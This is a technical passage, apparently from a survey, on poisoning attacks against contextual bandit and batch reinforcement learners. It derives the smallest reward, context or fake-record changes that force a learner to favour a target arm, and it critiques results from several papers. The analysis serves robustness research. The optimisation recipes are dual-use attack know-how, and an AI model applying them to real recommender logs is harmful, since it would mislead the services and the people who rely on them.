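Ma and colleagues first tested the attack on artificial data with 5 arms and 10 features. They drew each arm's true coefficient vector and 1,000 past contexts at random from the vectors of length 1. They simulated every arm's reward in each context, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and logged one arm per context, chosen at random with a mild preference for higher rewards. The learner was OFUL with λ = 1. The attacker picked a random target context and tried to promote the arm with the lowest upper confidence bound there. They repeated the experiment 100 times with fresh data.

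All 100 attacks succeeded. This was expected because each arm had roughly 200 records and only 10 features, so an attacker who could change rewards without limit had many ways to succeed. The size of the perturbations is more informative. Ma and colleagues report a median poisoning effort ratio, ‖Δ‖/‖y‖, of 0.26, where the ratio is the Euclidean norm of all the reward changes divided by that of all the original rewards.

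Ma and colleagues then write that the attacker "needs to only manipulate about 26% of the rewards", which is a mistake, because the ratio compares two norms and does not count records. The smallest perturbation alters nearly every reward of every arm it moves, since a randomly drawn context almost never has an influence of exactly zero. In the trial they single out as representative, the attack moved three of the five arms, so it must have altered about 600 of the 1,000 rewards. The ratio can also be much larger than the share of altered records. In their test on Yahoo's click log, where each reward had to be 0 or 1, one attack flipped 82 of 8,000 rewards, or 1%, but had a ratio of 0.572 because clicks were rare and the norm of the original rewards was therefore small.

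The representative five-arm trial described earlier fits the pattern the level rule predicts, with c = 0.605 and ε = 0.001. The target, arm 2, rose from 0.097 to 0.605, arms 3 and 5 fell from 0.959 and 0.818 to 0.604, and the other two arms did not change.

The paper doesn't list the values of w_a, so we can't use the trial to confirm the exact level. If w_a were the same for arms 2, 3 and 5, the rule would give c = (0.097 + 0.960 + 0.819)/3, or 0.625. If only the two rivals had equal w_a, a level of 0.605 would mean that w_a was about 11% smaller for arm 2 than for them. A difference of that size is not surprising with about 200 random records per arm.

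A rough calculation also gives about the right effort. With 200 contexts spread evenly over 10 dimensions, X_aᵀX_a is close to 20 times the identity matrix, so V_a is close to 21I and w_a is about 20/21², or 0.045. The three movements in the trial are 0.508, 0.355 and 0.214, which together require a perturbation of norm about 3.1. The original rewards have a mean square of about 0.11, so the norm of all 1,000 rewards is about 10.5. The estimated ratio is therefore 0.29, close to the median of 0.26.

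The same approximation explains a pattern in Ma and colleagues' plots. If V_a is nearly a multiple of the identity, a record's influence is nearly proportional to x_iᵀx*, the similarity between its context and the target context. The attack lowered the rewards of arms 3 and 5 most where contexts were very similar to x*, and raised them where contexts pointed the opposite way. It did the reverse for arm 2.

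The figure of 0.26 probably overstates the effort an attacker would need against a learner that had collected its own log. Liu and Shroff ran 1,000 trials on bandits without contexts, again with 5 arms and 1,000 rounds, but let the learning algorithm choose the arms. The attacker again promoted the arm with the lowest expected reward. The effort ratios were below 2% for a UCB algorithm, below 5% for Thompson sampling, which picks arms by drawing random plausible values, and below 10% for ε-greedy, which mostly picks the arm with the best average so far. For a learner that uses plain averages, w_a is 1/m_a, where m_a is the number of records for arm a, so raising the average of a rarely tried arm takes only a small change to the data. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, even the worst arm had a substantial share of the log. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the scale of the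 rewards, so the number of records per arm explains only part of the gap.

### Other ways to measure size

The reduction to K movements also works for the two norms that lead to linear programmes. To move arm a by s_a with the smallest sum of absolute changes, the attacker changes only the record whose influence is largest in absolute value. No other record gives more movement per unit of change, so spreading the change over several records can't reduce the total. That total is |s_a| divided by the absolute value of the largest influence. To raise the three-record article by 0.1 in the context (1, 0), the attacker adds 0.267 to the first reward and leaves the other two unchanged.

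If the attacker minimises the largest change instead, every reward changes by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its record's influence. That amount is |s_a| divided by the sum of the absolute influences. For the three-record article, the changes are +0.133, −0.133 and +0.133.

Minimising the sum of absolute changes tends to concentrate the attack on a few arms and a few records. In the worked example, moving an upper confidence bound by 1 takes a total change of 5 on arm 3 and 10 on arm 1 or arm 2. Raising arm 3 always requires less change, so the attacker raises it by the full 0.489 and leaves the rivals alone, for a total change of about 2.45. If all of that went on one record, a click logged as more than 2 would reveal the attack. A limit on the size of each reward would force the attacker to spread the change across records.

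For the largest change, there is no need to sort anything. Let q_a be the sum of the absolute influences of arm a. If no reward may change by more than t, the target can gain at most t(q_{a*} + q_a) on arm a, so the smallest workable t is the largest value of

(u_a + ε − u_{a*})/(q_{a*} + q_a)

over all the rivals, or zero if the target already leads them all by ε. In the worked example arm 1 sets the limit, at 0.489/(0.8 + 0.9), or 0.288.

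These reduced problems are forms of isotonic regression, a well-known statistical method that fits values that must obey a given order. Here the order is a tree with the target arm at the root and the rivals as its branches. *L infinity Isotonic Regression for Linear, Multidimensional, and Tree Orders* (2015) lists earlier algorithms for minimising absolute errors, squared errors or the largest error, all of which take time of order n log n on a tree with n nodes. It also gives an algorithm for minimising the largest error in time proportional to n.

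### Solvers and running cost

It is often easier to solve the original programme with general software. CVXPY, a Python package, lets the user write the objective and constraints much as they would on paper, then passes the problem to a separate solver. According to CVXPY's *Solver Features*, the default for a quadratic programme is OSQP, which factorises one matrix at the start and then repeats a series of quick steps that bring it closer to the solution.

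CVXPY also reports a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, which is the rate at which the optimal objective value rises as the constraint tightens. When the objective is the sum of squares, the multiplier for a rival is 2(u_a − c + ε)₊/w_a, which can be used to check a solver's answer. In the worked example, the multiplier is about 3.91 for arm 1 and zero for arm 2, so increasing ε by 0.001 adds about 0.004 to the sum of squares, and a slightly better arm 2 would have made no difference.

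Numerical accuracy matters because the smallest perturbation puts the target exactly on the boundary of the constraints. *Goldfarb-Idnani Revisited* (2026) compares several solvers on problems where many constraints hold with equality. Clarabel, an interior-point solver that approaches such boundaries from inside the permitted region, had errors between 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ when set to an accuracy of 10⁻⁹. An active-set method, which works out which constraints hold with equality and solves for that case, had errors of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. An error of 4 × 10⁻⁵ in an upper confidence bound could turn a tie into a loss for the target, but a margin of 0.001 is more than large enough to prevent this. The sorting procedure for c is a simple active-set method, since it determines which rivals the attacker has to lower.

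The full programme grows more slowly than its dimensions suggest, because each rival constraint involves only the records of the target and one rival. With 8,000 visits spread evenly over 20 articles, each constraint has 800 non-zero coefficients, so the 19 constraints have 15,200 out of a possible 152,000. As long as the visits are evenly spread, the total stays close to twice the number of visits, however many articles there are. The best solver for a small programme may not be the best for a large one. In the benchmarks in *Warm-IP* (2026), Clarabel did best on small and medium quadratic programmes. The paper's new method was usually fastest on large ones, where OSQP did much worse.

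The level rule avoids nearly all of this work. It needs u_a and w_a for each arm, and both come from V_a and X_aᵀy_a, which the learner already needs to compute its estimates. Once the inverse of V_a is available, each arm takes on the order of d² multiplications, where d is the number of features, and the rule then sorts K numbers. The size of the smallest perturbation, √(Σ_a s_a²/w_a), follows without another pass through the log. The attacker needs the individual records only to compute the changes themselves, which takes about d multiplications per record. An engineer who only wants to know how robust the learner is can skip this step and repeat the calculation for thousands of visitors.

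### Several target contexts

With several target contexts, a change that raises an arm's estimated reward in one context usually shifts it in the others too. The attacker can therefore no longer choose a separate level for each context, and sorting the arms is not enough to find the smallest change.

Part of the reduction still applies. Any part of Δ_a at right angles to all of arm a's influence vectors makes the perturbation larger without affecting any target context, so the smallest perturbation has no such part. These influence vectors all have the form X_aV_a⁻¹x, with a different x for each context, so the smallest change to arm a's rewards is X_av_a for some vector v_a with d entries. The programme therefore needs only K × d unknowns. For 20 articles and six features, that means 120 unknowns instead of 8,000, however many target contexts there are. The number of constraints stays the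 same, so a solver is still needed to find the vectors v_a.

For the three-record article, the smallest reward change that raises the prediction in context (1, 0) by 0.1 also lowers the prediction in context (0, 1) by 0.014. The smallest change that raises both predictions by 0.1 alters the rewards by 0.133, 0.133 and 0.267, and has a norm of 0.327. The norm would be 0.302 if the two influence vectors kept their lengths but were at right angles. When the influence vectors for different contexts are at right angles for every arm, the problem splits into a separate level rule for each context, and the squared norm of the total change is the sum of the squared norms for the individual contexts.

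## Which restrictions and which kinds of tampering break convexity?

In the two-article example, the smallest perturbation lowers each of article A's four rewards by 0.589 and raises each of article B's 24 rewards by 0.118. Two of A's visitors didn't click, so their rewards would become −0.589, and the ten clicks on B would become 1.118. Anyone who opened the log would notice these values, because the original rewards are all 0 or 1. A realistic attacker has to keep the data in their usual format, and may also want to change something other than the rewards. The search stays convex under only some of these restrictions and kinds of tampering.

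### Rewards confined to an interval

If every altered reward must stay between 0 and 1, each record adds two conditions, y_i + Δ_i ≥ 0 and y_i + Δ_i ≤ 1. Both are linear, so the problem is still a quadratic programme.

The optimality conditions show how these limits change the solution. They attach a multiplier μ_a ≥ 0 to each rival's condition, and the multiplier is zero if the target beats that rival with room to spare. With the right multipliers, the smallest perturbation is also the one that minimises

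Σ_i Δ_i² − Σ_{a≠a*} μ_a (p_{a*}ᵀΔ_{a*} − p_aᵀΔ_a)

within the limits on each reward. No term multiplies the changes to two different records, so the attacker can work out each change separately. For record i of the target arm, the terms are Δ_i² − M p_i Δ_i, where p_i is the record's influence and M is the sum of the multipliers. This is a parabola with its lowest point at ½Mp_i. If a change of that size would take the reward past 0 or 1, the best permitted change stops at the limit. The same reasoning applies to the rivals, which gives

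Δ_i = clip(½M p_i) for the target arm, and Δ_i = clip(−½μ_a p_i) for rival a,

where "clip" replaces a number outside the range from −y_i to 1 − y_i with the nearer end of that range. Without limits, the change to each arm's rewards is a multiple of its influence vector. With limits, it is a clipped multiple.

In the two-article example, the attacker can lower only the two clicks on A and raise only the 14 non-clicks on B. Let t be half the multiplier. Each of these clicks falls by 0.2t, and each of these non-clicks rises by 0.04t. B gains 0.1024 on A per unit of t until t = 5, when A's clicks reach zero and the gain is 0.512. After that, only B's rewards can change, and the gain per unit drops to 0.0224. B needs 0.584 (the deficit of 0.583 plus the margin of 0.001), so t is about 8.21. The attacker erases both clicks on A and raises B's 14 non-clicks to 0.329. The perturbation's norm is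 1.87, compared with 1.31 without the limits.

The gain is a continuous, piecewise linear function of t that never decreases, and its slope changes where a reward reaches its limit. *A fast algorithm for quadratic resource allocation problems with nested constraints* (2020) solves problems of this kind by searching through those breakpoints until it finds two neighbouring ones that bracket the answer. *Active Set Algorithm for Large-Scale Continuous Knapsack Problems* (2010) combines bisection with quadratic interpolation. With several rivals, the attacker can still search for a single level, as in the unrestricted case, solving one small clipped problem per arm at each level.

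### Clicks that must be 0 or 1

A click log records each reward as 0 or 1, so an altered reward of 0.329 looks wrong even though it is within the limits. If every altered reward must be exactly 0 or 1, the permitted set is no longer convex and the search becomes an integer programme. The two-article log has 28 rewards, so it has about 268 million possible altered versions. For a log of 8,000 visits, the number of versions has more than 2,400 digits. Integer solvers can rule out many versions without checking each one, but in general they are not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

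Ma and colleagues relax the problem by allowing every value from 0 to 1. They solve the quadratic programme, then round each altered reward to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Rounding changes the learner's estimates again, so the attacker has to rerun the learner's rule on the rounded log to check that the learner still favours the target.

In the two-article example, rounding either makes the attack fail or uses more flips than necessary. With a threshold of 0.329 or more, rounding removes the two clicks on A and adds none to B. B then gains only 0.4, and the learner still picks A. With a lower threshold, all 14 of B's non-clicks become clicks, and the attack succeeds with 16 flips. The minimum is seven flips, consisting of both clicks on A and five non-clicks on B. The example is extreme because all of B's non-clicks have the same influence, so no threshold can separate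 them. When contexts vary, a threshold can pick out the most influential records. Ma and colleagues try 10,000 evenly spaced thresholds, discard those for which the target loses, and keep the one with the fewest flips.

The relaxed solution gives a lower bound on the number of flips an attack needs, even if rounding it doesn't produce a good attack. Each flip in a click log changes a reward by exactly 1, so the sum of squared changes equals the number of flips. The relaxed problem allows every solution the integer problem allows, and more, so its minimum can't be higher. In the example this minimum is 3.51, so any successful attack needs at least four flips.

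With a single target context, the attacker can avoid rounding, although Ma and colleagues don't mention this. Every flip counts equally, so an attacker who makes m flips on the target arm should choose the m flips that raise its estimate most. The new estimate determines how far each rival's estimate must fall, and the attacker can achieve this with the fewest flips by starting with the most influential ones. Trying every m and keeping the smallest total gives the true minimum, and the attacker has to sort each arm's records only once. The method fails for several target contexts, because a flip that helps in one context may hurt in another.

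### The Yahoo click log

Ma and colleagues tested relaxation and rounding on the Yahoo log of 8,000 visits and 20 articles, which covers part of a three-hour period on 1 May 2009 when the pool of articles didn't change. They attacked OFUL in three target contexts and succeeded in all of them. The contexts were the most common in a test set of 163,667 visits, one of middling frequency and the rarest. In each case the target was the article with the lowest upper confidence bound for that context.

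| Target user | Appearances in test set | Target article | Flipped rewards | Share of log | Effort ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 5,508 | 8 | 82 | 1.0% | 0.572 |
| Middle | 106 | 3 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.189 |
| Rarest | 1 | 8 | 19 | 0.2% | 0.275 |

The effort ratios look large beside the shares because clicks were rare. Since ‖Δ‖² counts the flips and ‖y‖² counts the original clicks, the effort ratio is the square root of flips divided by clicks. All three ratios imply that the log contained 251 clicks, a click rate of about 3%.

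The 1% figure probably understates the attack on the most common user. All 82 flips added clicks to a single article, and they equal a third of the genuine clicks in the log. If the site had shown the 20 articles equally often, each would have had about 400 visits and 12 or 13 clicks, and the attack would have raised the target's click rate from about 3% to about 24%. The nine flips for the middle user would be much easier to miss.

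For the same target article, the most common user required more than four times as many flips as the rarest. This may be because the learner had more data on contexts like the most common user's. But the gap the target had to close can also differ between users, and the middle user required the fewest flips.

In all three cases the attack only added clicks to the target article, and the rounding rule helps to explain why. The best thresholds were 0.0449, 0.1911 and 0.0439. The rule turned a non-click on the target into a click if the relaxed solution raised it above the threshold, but removed a click on a rival only if the relaxed solution lowered it nearly to zero. Because the same threshold governs both kinds of flip, the search may have missed a smaller combination of added and removed clicks, so the counts in the table are upper limits on the smallest number of flips.

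### Altering the contexts in the log

A change to a recorded context alters X_a and therefore V_a⁻¹. The estimate isn't linear in the contexts, as the earlier one-record example showed, and the exploration bonus is no longer a constant. The attacker can avoid the matrix inverse by treating the learner's coefficients θ as further unknowns and requiring them to satisfy

(X_aᵀX_a + λI)θ = X_aᵀy_a.

But this condition multiplies unknown contexts by unknown coefficients, which makes the problem non-convex, as such products did in the ridge regression attack with added records. For example, the condition uv = 1 holds at (½, 2) and (2, ½) but not at their midpoint (1¼, 1¼), where the product is about 1.56. Such a condition is called bilinear because it is linear in each unknown when the other is fixed.

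*Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (King, Do and Chen, 2023) studies a related problem with bilinear conditions. The learner controls a physical system, such as a car's suspension. The system's state x (such as positions and speeds) changes at the rate Ax + Bu, where u is the control input, and the running cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The learner estimates A and B from stored measurements by least squares, then computes the rule u = Kx with the lowest total cost. The attacker wants the learner to compute a different rule, K†, and may alter only the stored states.

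For K† to look optimal, the altered data must lead the learner to a matrix Ã that satisfies

ÃᵀP + P(Ã + BK†) + Q = 0 and RK† = −BᵀP,

where P is an unknown matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and xᵀPx is the lowest future cost from state x under the false model. The attacker works with estimates of B, Q and R. The first equation contains the products ÃᵀP and PÃ, and both matrices are unknown. If the system had as many independent controls as state variables, the second equation would determine P completely, and the first would then be linear in Ã. In both of King and colleagues' case studies there are fewer controls than state variables, so part of P remains free and the products stay.

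King and colleagues exploit the bilinear structure by fixing P to find the best Ã, then fixing Ã to find the best P. After each round, they adjust multipliers that penalise violations of the two equations. Each step is convex, but the whole procedure guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, where small adjustments bring no improvement, so a better solution may exist elsewhere.

They also simplify the objective. The original aim is to change the stored states as little as possible, but they find the Ã closest to the learner's estimate of A from the unaltered data, then simulate the false system to generate the altered states. Small errors in the dynamics can build up over time, so even a perfect solution to the simplified problem might not give the smallest change to the log.

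The attack came close to its target in a random system with four state variables and two controls. The largest error in the learned rule was a value of 9.22 instead of 9.36. In the suspension example, the attacker wanted the rule that would suit a much softer spring. The first of the four coefficients moved from −0.31 to −1.70, close to the intended −1.74. The third rose from 30.52 to only 30.8, short of the intended 32.1. King and colleagues describe the remaining error as small, which is true relative to the size of the coefficient, but the increase was less than a fifth of what the attacker intended.

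### Altering the context at decision time

An attacker can also change the context a trained model receives instead of its training data. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of malware on one person's computer that edits the browsing history a recommender system receives. The true context is x†, and the learner receives x† + y. The attacker looks for the shortest y that makes the learner choose a target arm. The learner has already computed its estimates and the matrices V_a, so no inverse depends on y, but the search can still be non-convex.

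The difficulty comes from the exploration bonus. The target a* beats arm a by a margin ξ if

(x† + y)ᵀ(θ̂_{a*} − θ̂_a) + α_{a*}‖x† + y‖_{V_{a*}⁻¹} ≥ ξ + α_a‖x† + y‖_{V_a⁻¹}.

The first term is linear in y. The rival's bonus on the right is a convex function of y, and a convex function on the smaller side of an inequality gives a convex set of solutions. The target's bonus is also convex, but it is on the larger side. Suppose the learner has little data on the target article for readers with extreme values of some feature. Moving the feature far up or far down would raise the target's bonus enough for the target to win, but leaving it in the middle would not, so the set of successful changes has a gap and is not convex.

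For LinUCB, Garcelon and colleagues get around this by dropping the target's bonus from the inequality, so the target's estimate alone must exceed every rival's upper confidence bound. This gives a second-order cone programme, a type of convex programme in which the length of one linear expression must stay below another linear expression. The new condition is stricter than the original, the opposite of the Yahoo case, although they call it a relaxation. Any y that satisfies it misleads the learner, but that y may be longer than necessary, and there may be no such y even when an attack exists.

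An ε-greedy learner has no bonus, so when it isn't exploring at random, it picks the arm with the highest estimate. The conditions are therefore linear in y, and the exact search is a quadratic programme. Linear Thompson sampling draws random coefficients for each arm, so the attacker can only require that the target win with high probability (95% in the experiments). Garcelon and colleagues replace this requirement with a stricter one that separately limits each rival's chance of beating the target, which again gives a second-order cone programme. If any of several target arms will do, the attacker solves one problem per arm and keeps the shortest y.

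Garcelon and colleagues tested these attacks on simulated data, Jester joke ratings and MovieLens film ratings. Without an attack, the learners almost never chose the target.

| Learner | Problem solved | Simulated data | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | Exact, quadratic programme | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| LinUCB | Exact, not convex | 88.30% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| LinUCB | Stricter, second-order cone | 13.76% | 97.81% | 4.09% |
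| Thompson sampling | Stricter, second-order cone | 18.21% | 80.48% | 5.56% |

The convex version for LinUCB is therefore a poor substitute for the exact problem on two of the three data sets. It has a solution only if the target's estimated coefficient vector lies outside the convex hull of the rivals' confidence sets, which is the smallest convex set containing all the rivals' plausible coefficient vectors. If the target's vector lies inside, at least one rival in every context has an upper confidence bound as high as the target's estimated reward. Garcelon and colleagues attribute the good result on Jester to well-separated arms, since only 5% of its true coefficient vectors lie inside the hull of the others, compared with 8% for MovieLens and 20% for the simulated data. Separation can't be the whole explanation, because the attack did worse on MovieLens than on the simulated data. The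 size of the confidence sets also matters, and it depends on how much data the learner has about each arm.

A different attack in the same paper alters contexts while LinUCB is still learning from them, without solving any programme. Whenever the learner is about to choose an arm outside the target set, the attacker multiplies the context by a factor κ. This doesn't affect the current choice, since it multiplies every arm's upper confidence bound by κ as well. But the reward still comes from the real context, so the learner stores an ordinary reward next to an unusually large context. If every record of an arm is scaled in this way, its estimate becomes

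(λI + κ²XᵀX)⁻¹κXᵀy = (1/κ)((λ/κ²)I + XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

which is roughly the honest estimate divided by κ. The arm's bonus shrinks as well. With 30% of the arms as targets, LinUCB chose a target arm in at least 98% of rounds on all three data sets, up from about 30%. The attack makes no attempt to be as small as possible, however. The factor is 2 divided by a lower bound on the target's expected reward, so if that bound is 0.2, the altered contexts are ten times their normal length unless the attacker caps them.

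When a bandit predicts rewards with a neural network, even the estimated reward isn't linear in the context. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) searches for context changes by gradient descent on a model trained to imitate the learner.

### Adding records

Fake records change an arm's exploration bonus as well as its estimate, and the attacker can only add a whole number of them.

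The two-article example, with LinUCB's α of 2.36, shows how differently this behaves from editing rewards. Suppose the attacker adds m fake clicks to B. Its upper confidence bound becomes

(10 + m)/(25 + m) + 2.36/√(25 + m).

The first term rises with m and the second falls. Their sum peaks at about 1.09 after 137 fake clicks and then declines towards 1. It never reaches A's bound of 1.455, so no number of fake clicks on B is enough. But seven fake non-clicks on A are enough, because they lower its bound to 0.847, below B's 0.872. The lower estimate accounts for 0.233 of the fall and the smaller bonus for 0.374, so the attack works mainly by making the learner more certain about A.

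Zeng and colleagues attack bandits without contexts. The attacker can act only before the first round, by adding fake records to a small genuine log, and each fake reward must lie in the valid range from r_min to r_max. The learner then receives only genuine rewards until round T. The attacker wants the learner to choose the target arm in every one of these rounds with high probability. The learner is a UCB algorithm that adds a bonus of 3σ√(log t/N) to each arm's average reward, where t is the round and N is the arm's number of records.

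The attack chooses a threshold and then calculates how many fake records will keep the target's average above it and the rivals' averages below it. This doesn't require a solver. Every fake reward is r_max for the target and r_min for the rivals. The hardest case is a target whose true mean is close to r_min. Suppose the threshold is r_min + ρ, and let R = r_max − r_min.

- The fake rewards for the target have to outweigh up to T genuine rewards near r_min. This takes about ρT/R records.
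- Each rival's bonus has to fall to about ρ, which takes about 9σ² log T/ρ² records. With K arms there are K − 1 rivals.

The approximate total is

ρT/R + 9σ²(K − 1) log T/ρ².

The first term grows with ρ and the second shrinks. Both are convex in ρ, so the approximate version is a convex problem in one unknown, even though the original is an integer problem with a condition for every future round. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives ρ³ = 18Rσ²(K − 1) log T/T. At this value the first term is twice the second, and the total is of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3).

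Zeng and colleagues prove that when the target's mean is close enough to r_min, no successful attack on this learner can do better to leading order, and any attack that uses the fewest fake records to leading order must use about two-thirds of them to promote the target. Earlier attacks mostly lowered the rivals' rewards. Doing only that takes many fake records here, because after many genuine low rewards the target's upper confidence bound falls almost to r_min, and the rivals' bonuses would have to shrink to almost nothing too. If the target's mean is well above r_min, the attacker needs only about K log T records, nearly all of them for the rivals.

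The attack can require many fake records even though their number grows more slowly than T. With ten arms, a million rounds, σ = 0.5 and rewards of 0 or 1, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, or 12% of all rounds. Zeng and colleagues used these settings in one of their MovieLens tests, where the target was *Glitter*, a film that only 11 of 669 viewers had rated 4 or higher. The attack made the learner choose the film in every online round of every run.

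The optimal split between arms depends on how the learner explores. It is the same for Thompson sampling in Zeng and colleagues' attack, but for ε-greedy it is half and half, because ε-greedy explores on a fixed schedule that extra records can't change. The results also assume that the learner treats every record in the log as genuine and that the genuine part of the log is small. With more genuine records, the averages would be harder to shift but the bonuses would already be smaller, so the attack could be harder or easier.

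## How do other update rules change the constraints?

If the learner uses something other than ridge regression with an upper confidence bound, the attacker still minimises the size of the perturbation Δ, but the constraint that makes the learner choose the target arm changes. The programme stays convex if the scores that determine the learner's choice are affine in the rewards. It can also stay convex when the learner chooses at random, though this is harder to show.

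### Learners that use averages

Liu and Shroff study bandits without contexts, where the learner keeps only the average reward of each arm a and the number of records for that arm, m_a. This is ridge regression with a single feature equal to 1 and no penalty, so every entry of arm a's influence vector is 1/m_a. The average after the attack, μ_a, is the original average plus 1/m_a times the sum of the changes to arm a's rewards, so it is affine in Δ.

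Some of these learners choose partly at random, so no attack can guarantee that they pick the target arm a*. Liu and Shroff therefore require the learner to pick a* in the next round, T + 1, with probability at least 1 − δ.

An ε-greedy learner explores with some small probability η, picking an arm uniformly at random. (The ε in its name is this exploration rate, which has nothing to do with the margin ε.) The rest of the time the highest average wins, so the attacker needs

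μ_{a*} − μ_a ≥ ε for every rival a.

The learner then picks the target unless it explores, which it does with probability η. When it explores, it picks one of the K arms at random and still picks the target one time in K, so the attack fails with probability η(K − 1)/K. In Liu and Shroff's simulations, with five arms and η = 1/t in round t, this is about 0.08% in round 1,001. The attacker can't reduce this probability, but doesn't need to know η to compute the attack.

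The UCB learner has the same bonus as the one that Zeng and colleagues attack, 3σ√(log t/m_a). It contains no rewards, so the condition is still linear:

μ_{a*} − μ_a ≥ ε + 3σ√(log(T + 1)) · (1/√m_a − 1/√m_{a*}).

If the target has fewer records than the rival, the last bracket is negative, and the target can win with a lower average.

Both problems are quadratic programmes, and both have a solution whenever every arm has at least one record. Whatever the target's average is, the attacker can subtract a large enough constant from each rival's rewards to put that rival far enough behind. This works because each reward's weight in its arm's average, 1/m_a, is never zero. With contexts it can fail, because an arm's influence vector may be zero in the target context. Liu and Shroff extend the result to other rules that compare averages, such as explore-then-commit, which first samples all the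 arms equally and then stays with the best one.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's expected reward, draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. *Thompson Sampling for 1-Dimensional Exponential Family Bandits* (Korda, Kaufmann and Munos, 2013) gives these distributions for several kinds of reward. If the noise is normal with known standard deviation σ and the prior is flat, the posterior for arm a is normal with mean μ_a and standard deviation σ/√m_a.

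Suppose the target's draw is x. A rival's draw is lower with probability Φ((x − μ_a)√m_a/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The draws are independent, so the probability that every rival is lower is the product of these terms. Averaging over the target's possible draws gives

P(a* wins) = ∫ ∏_{a≠a*} Φ((x − μ_a)√m_a/σ) f(x) dx,

where f is the density of the target's draw.

Liu and Shroff consider this integral too complicated to work with and replace it with a union bound, which uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The target loses only if some rival draws a higher value. The difference between the rival's draw and the target's is normal with mean μ_a − μ_{a*} and standard deviation d_a = σ√(1/m_a + 1/m_{a*}), so

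P(a* loses) ≤ Σ_{a≠a*} Φ((μ_a − μ_{a*})/d_a).

The attacker requires the right side to be at most δ.

The slope of Φ is the bell curve, which rises until zero and falls afterwards, so Φ is convex for negative arguments and concave for positive ones. Where the target leads, every argument in the sum is negative. Each argument is also affine in Δ, so the sum is convex in Δ, and the perturbations that keep it at or below δ form a convex set. Liu and Shroff add the conditions μ_a ≤ μ_{a*} to stay in this region and call them redundant if δ is below (K − 1)/2. The correct threshold is ½, since a single rival ahead of the target already contributes more than ½ to the sum. At δ = 0.05, the conditions are redundant under either threshold.

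The result is a convex programme with a quadratic objective and a curved constraint. Liu and Shroff also give a simpler version, which allows each rival an equal share δ/(K − 1) of the risk. The conditions then become linear:

μ_{a*} − μ_a ≥ z·d_a, where Φ(−z) = δ/(K − 1).

This is the ε-greedy programme with a separate margin for each rival. Garcelon and colleagues later used the same equal shares in their attack on contexts.

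Both versions are stricter than the original requirement, so the solution may be larger than the smallest perturbation that works. With five arms and δ = 0.05, the lead the target needs over its closest rivals, in multiples of d_a, is as follows:

| Position after the attack | Exact probability | Union bound | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tied rivals, all arms with equal records | 2.16 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
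| Four tied rivals, target with far fewer records | 1.64 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| One close rival, three far behind | 1.64 | 1.64 | 2.24 |

In the second row, most of the uncertainty comes from the target's draw. If that draw is low, all four rivals beat it at once, and the union bound counts this one event four times. This makes the required lead 36% larger than necessary. The perturbation usually grows by much less, because most of it is needed to close the original gap.

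The attacker could avoid this drawback altogether by solving the exact problem, which is also convex, though Liu and Shroff don't mention this. The draws equal the averages plus normal noise whose spread doesn't depend on the rewards, and the draws for which the target comes first form a convex set. By Prékopa's theorem, the probability that the draws land in this set is a log-concave function of the averages, so the averages for which the probability is at least 1 − δ also form a convex set. Garcelon and colleagues describe the exact computation of a similar expectation as an open problem, and there may be no closed formula, but a computer can evaluate an integral over one variable to high accuracy.

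Liu and Shroff's formulas give the posterior a mean of μ_a/σ² instead of μ_a, but keep the standard deviation at σ/√m_a. This is probably a slip, because μ_a/σ² is the posterior mean of a different quantity, λ/σ², where λ is the expected reward. Korda and colleagues list λ/σ² as the natural parameter of the normal model, but its posterior would have a standard deviation of 1/(σ√m_a).

The factor makes a big difference unless σ is close to 1. It replaces d_a with σ²d_a in the union bound, so with σ = 0.1 the required lead is 100 times smaller. For a target with 10 records and a rival with 900, the equal-shares version requires a lead of 0.0007 instead of 0.071. With a lead of 0.0007, a learner that uses the standard posterior would still draw a higher value for the rival about 49% of the time.

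The convexity argument also depends on normal rewards. For clicks, Korda and colleagues give a Beta posterior whose centre and spread both depend on the number of clicks. Liu and Shroff say that their relaxation extends to other distributions, but the proof assumes that the attacker cannot change the spread.

### Why the UCB attack was the cheapest

In Liu and Shroff's simulations, with five arms and 1,000 rounds, the effort ratios stayed below 10% for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. Every attack succeeded, with δ = 0.05 and a margin of 0.001. The target arm's expected reward was 0, the other four arms had random expected rewards between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

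The number of times each learner had tried the target explains much of this. Suppose m of the 1,000 records belong to the target and nearly all the rest belong to the best arm. Raising the target's average reward from 0 to the best arm's average, b, takes a perturbation with a norm of about b√m, while the original rewards have a norm of about b√1,000. The ratio is roughly √(m/1,000), or 3.2% for one record and 9.5% for nine.

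For UCB, the attacker doesn't have to close the whole gap between the arms' average rewards. A UCB learner returns to an arm whenever its index becomes the highest, so even the worst arm's index is never far below the others. A small change to the data is enough to make the target's index the highest, but the effect may not last, because the programme covers only the choice made straight after the refit. If the learner keeps that policy for a whole batch, it chooses the target throughout the batch, but if it updates after every reward, a few genuine rewards could undo the attack.

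Zeng and colleagues use a condition that covers later rounds and doesn't depend on the details of the update rule. It applies to learners that can return only a limited number of times to an arm whose average stays below the highest, including UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. The attacker only has to keep the target's average above a threshold and every rival's at or below it, because the learner can then choose the rivals only a limited number of times. This approach needs more fake records, since the attacker must allow for the rewards that the rivals might still collect.

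### Planning from a batch of experience

In reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state as well as the reward, so a good learner has to plan ahead. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) attacks a learner that plans from stored records, each containing a state s, an action a, a reward and the next state s′. The learner estimates the transition probabilities P̂(s′|s, a) from the observed frequencies, and the expected reward R̂(s, a) as the average reward recorded for that state and action. It is still a linear-reward learner, with one feature per state–action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 otherwise.

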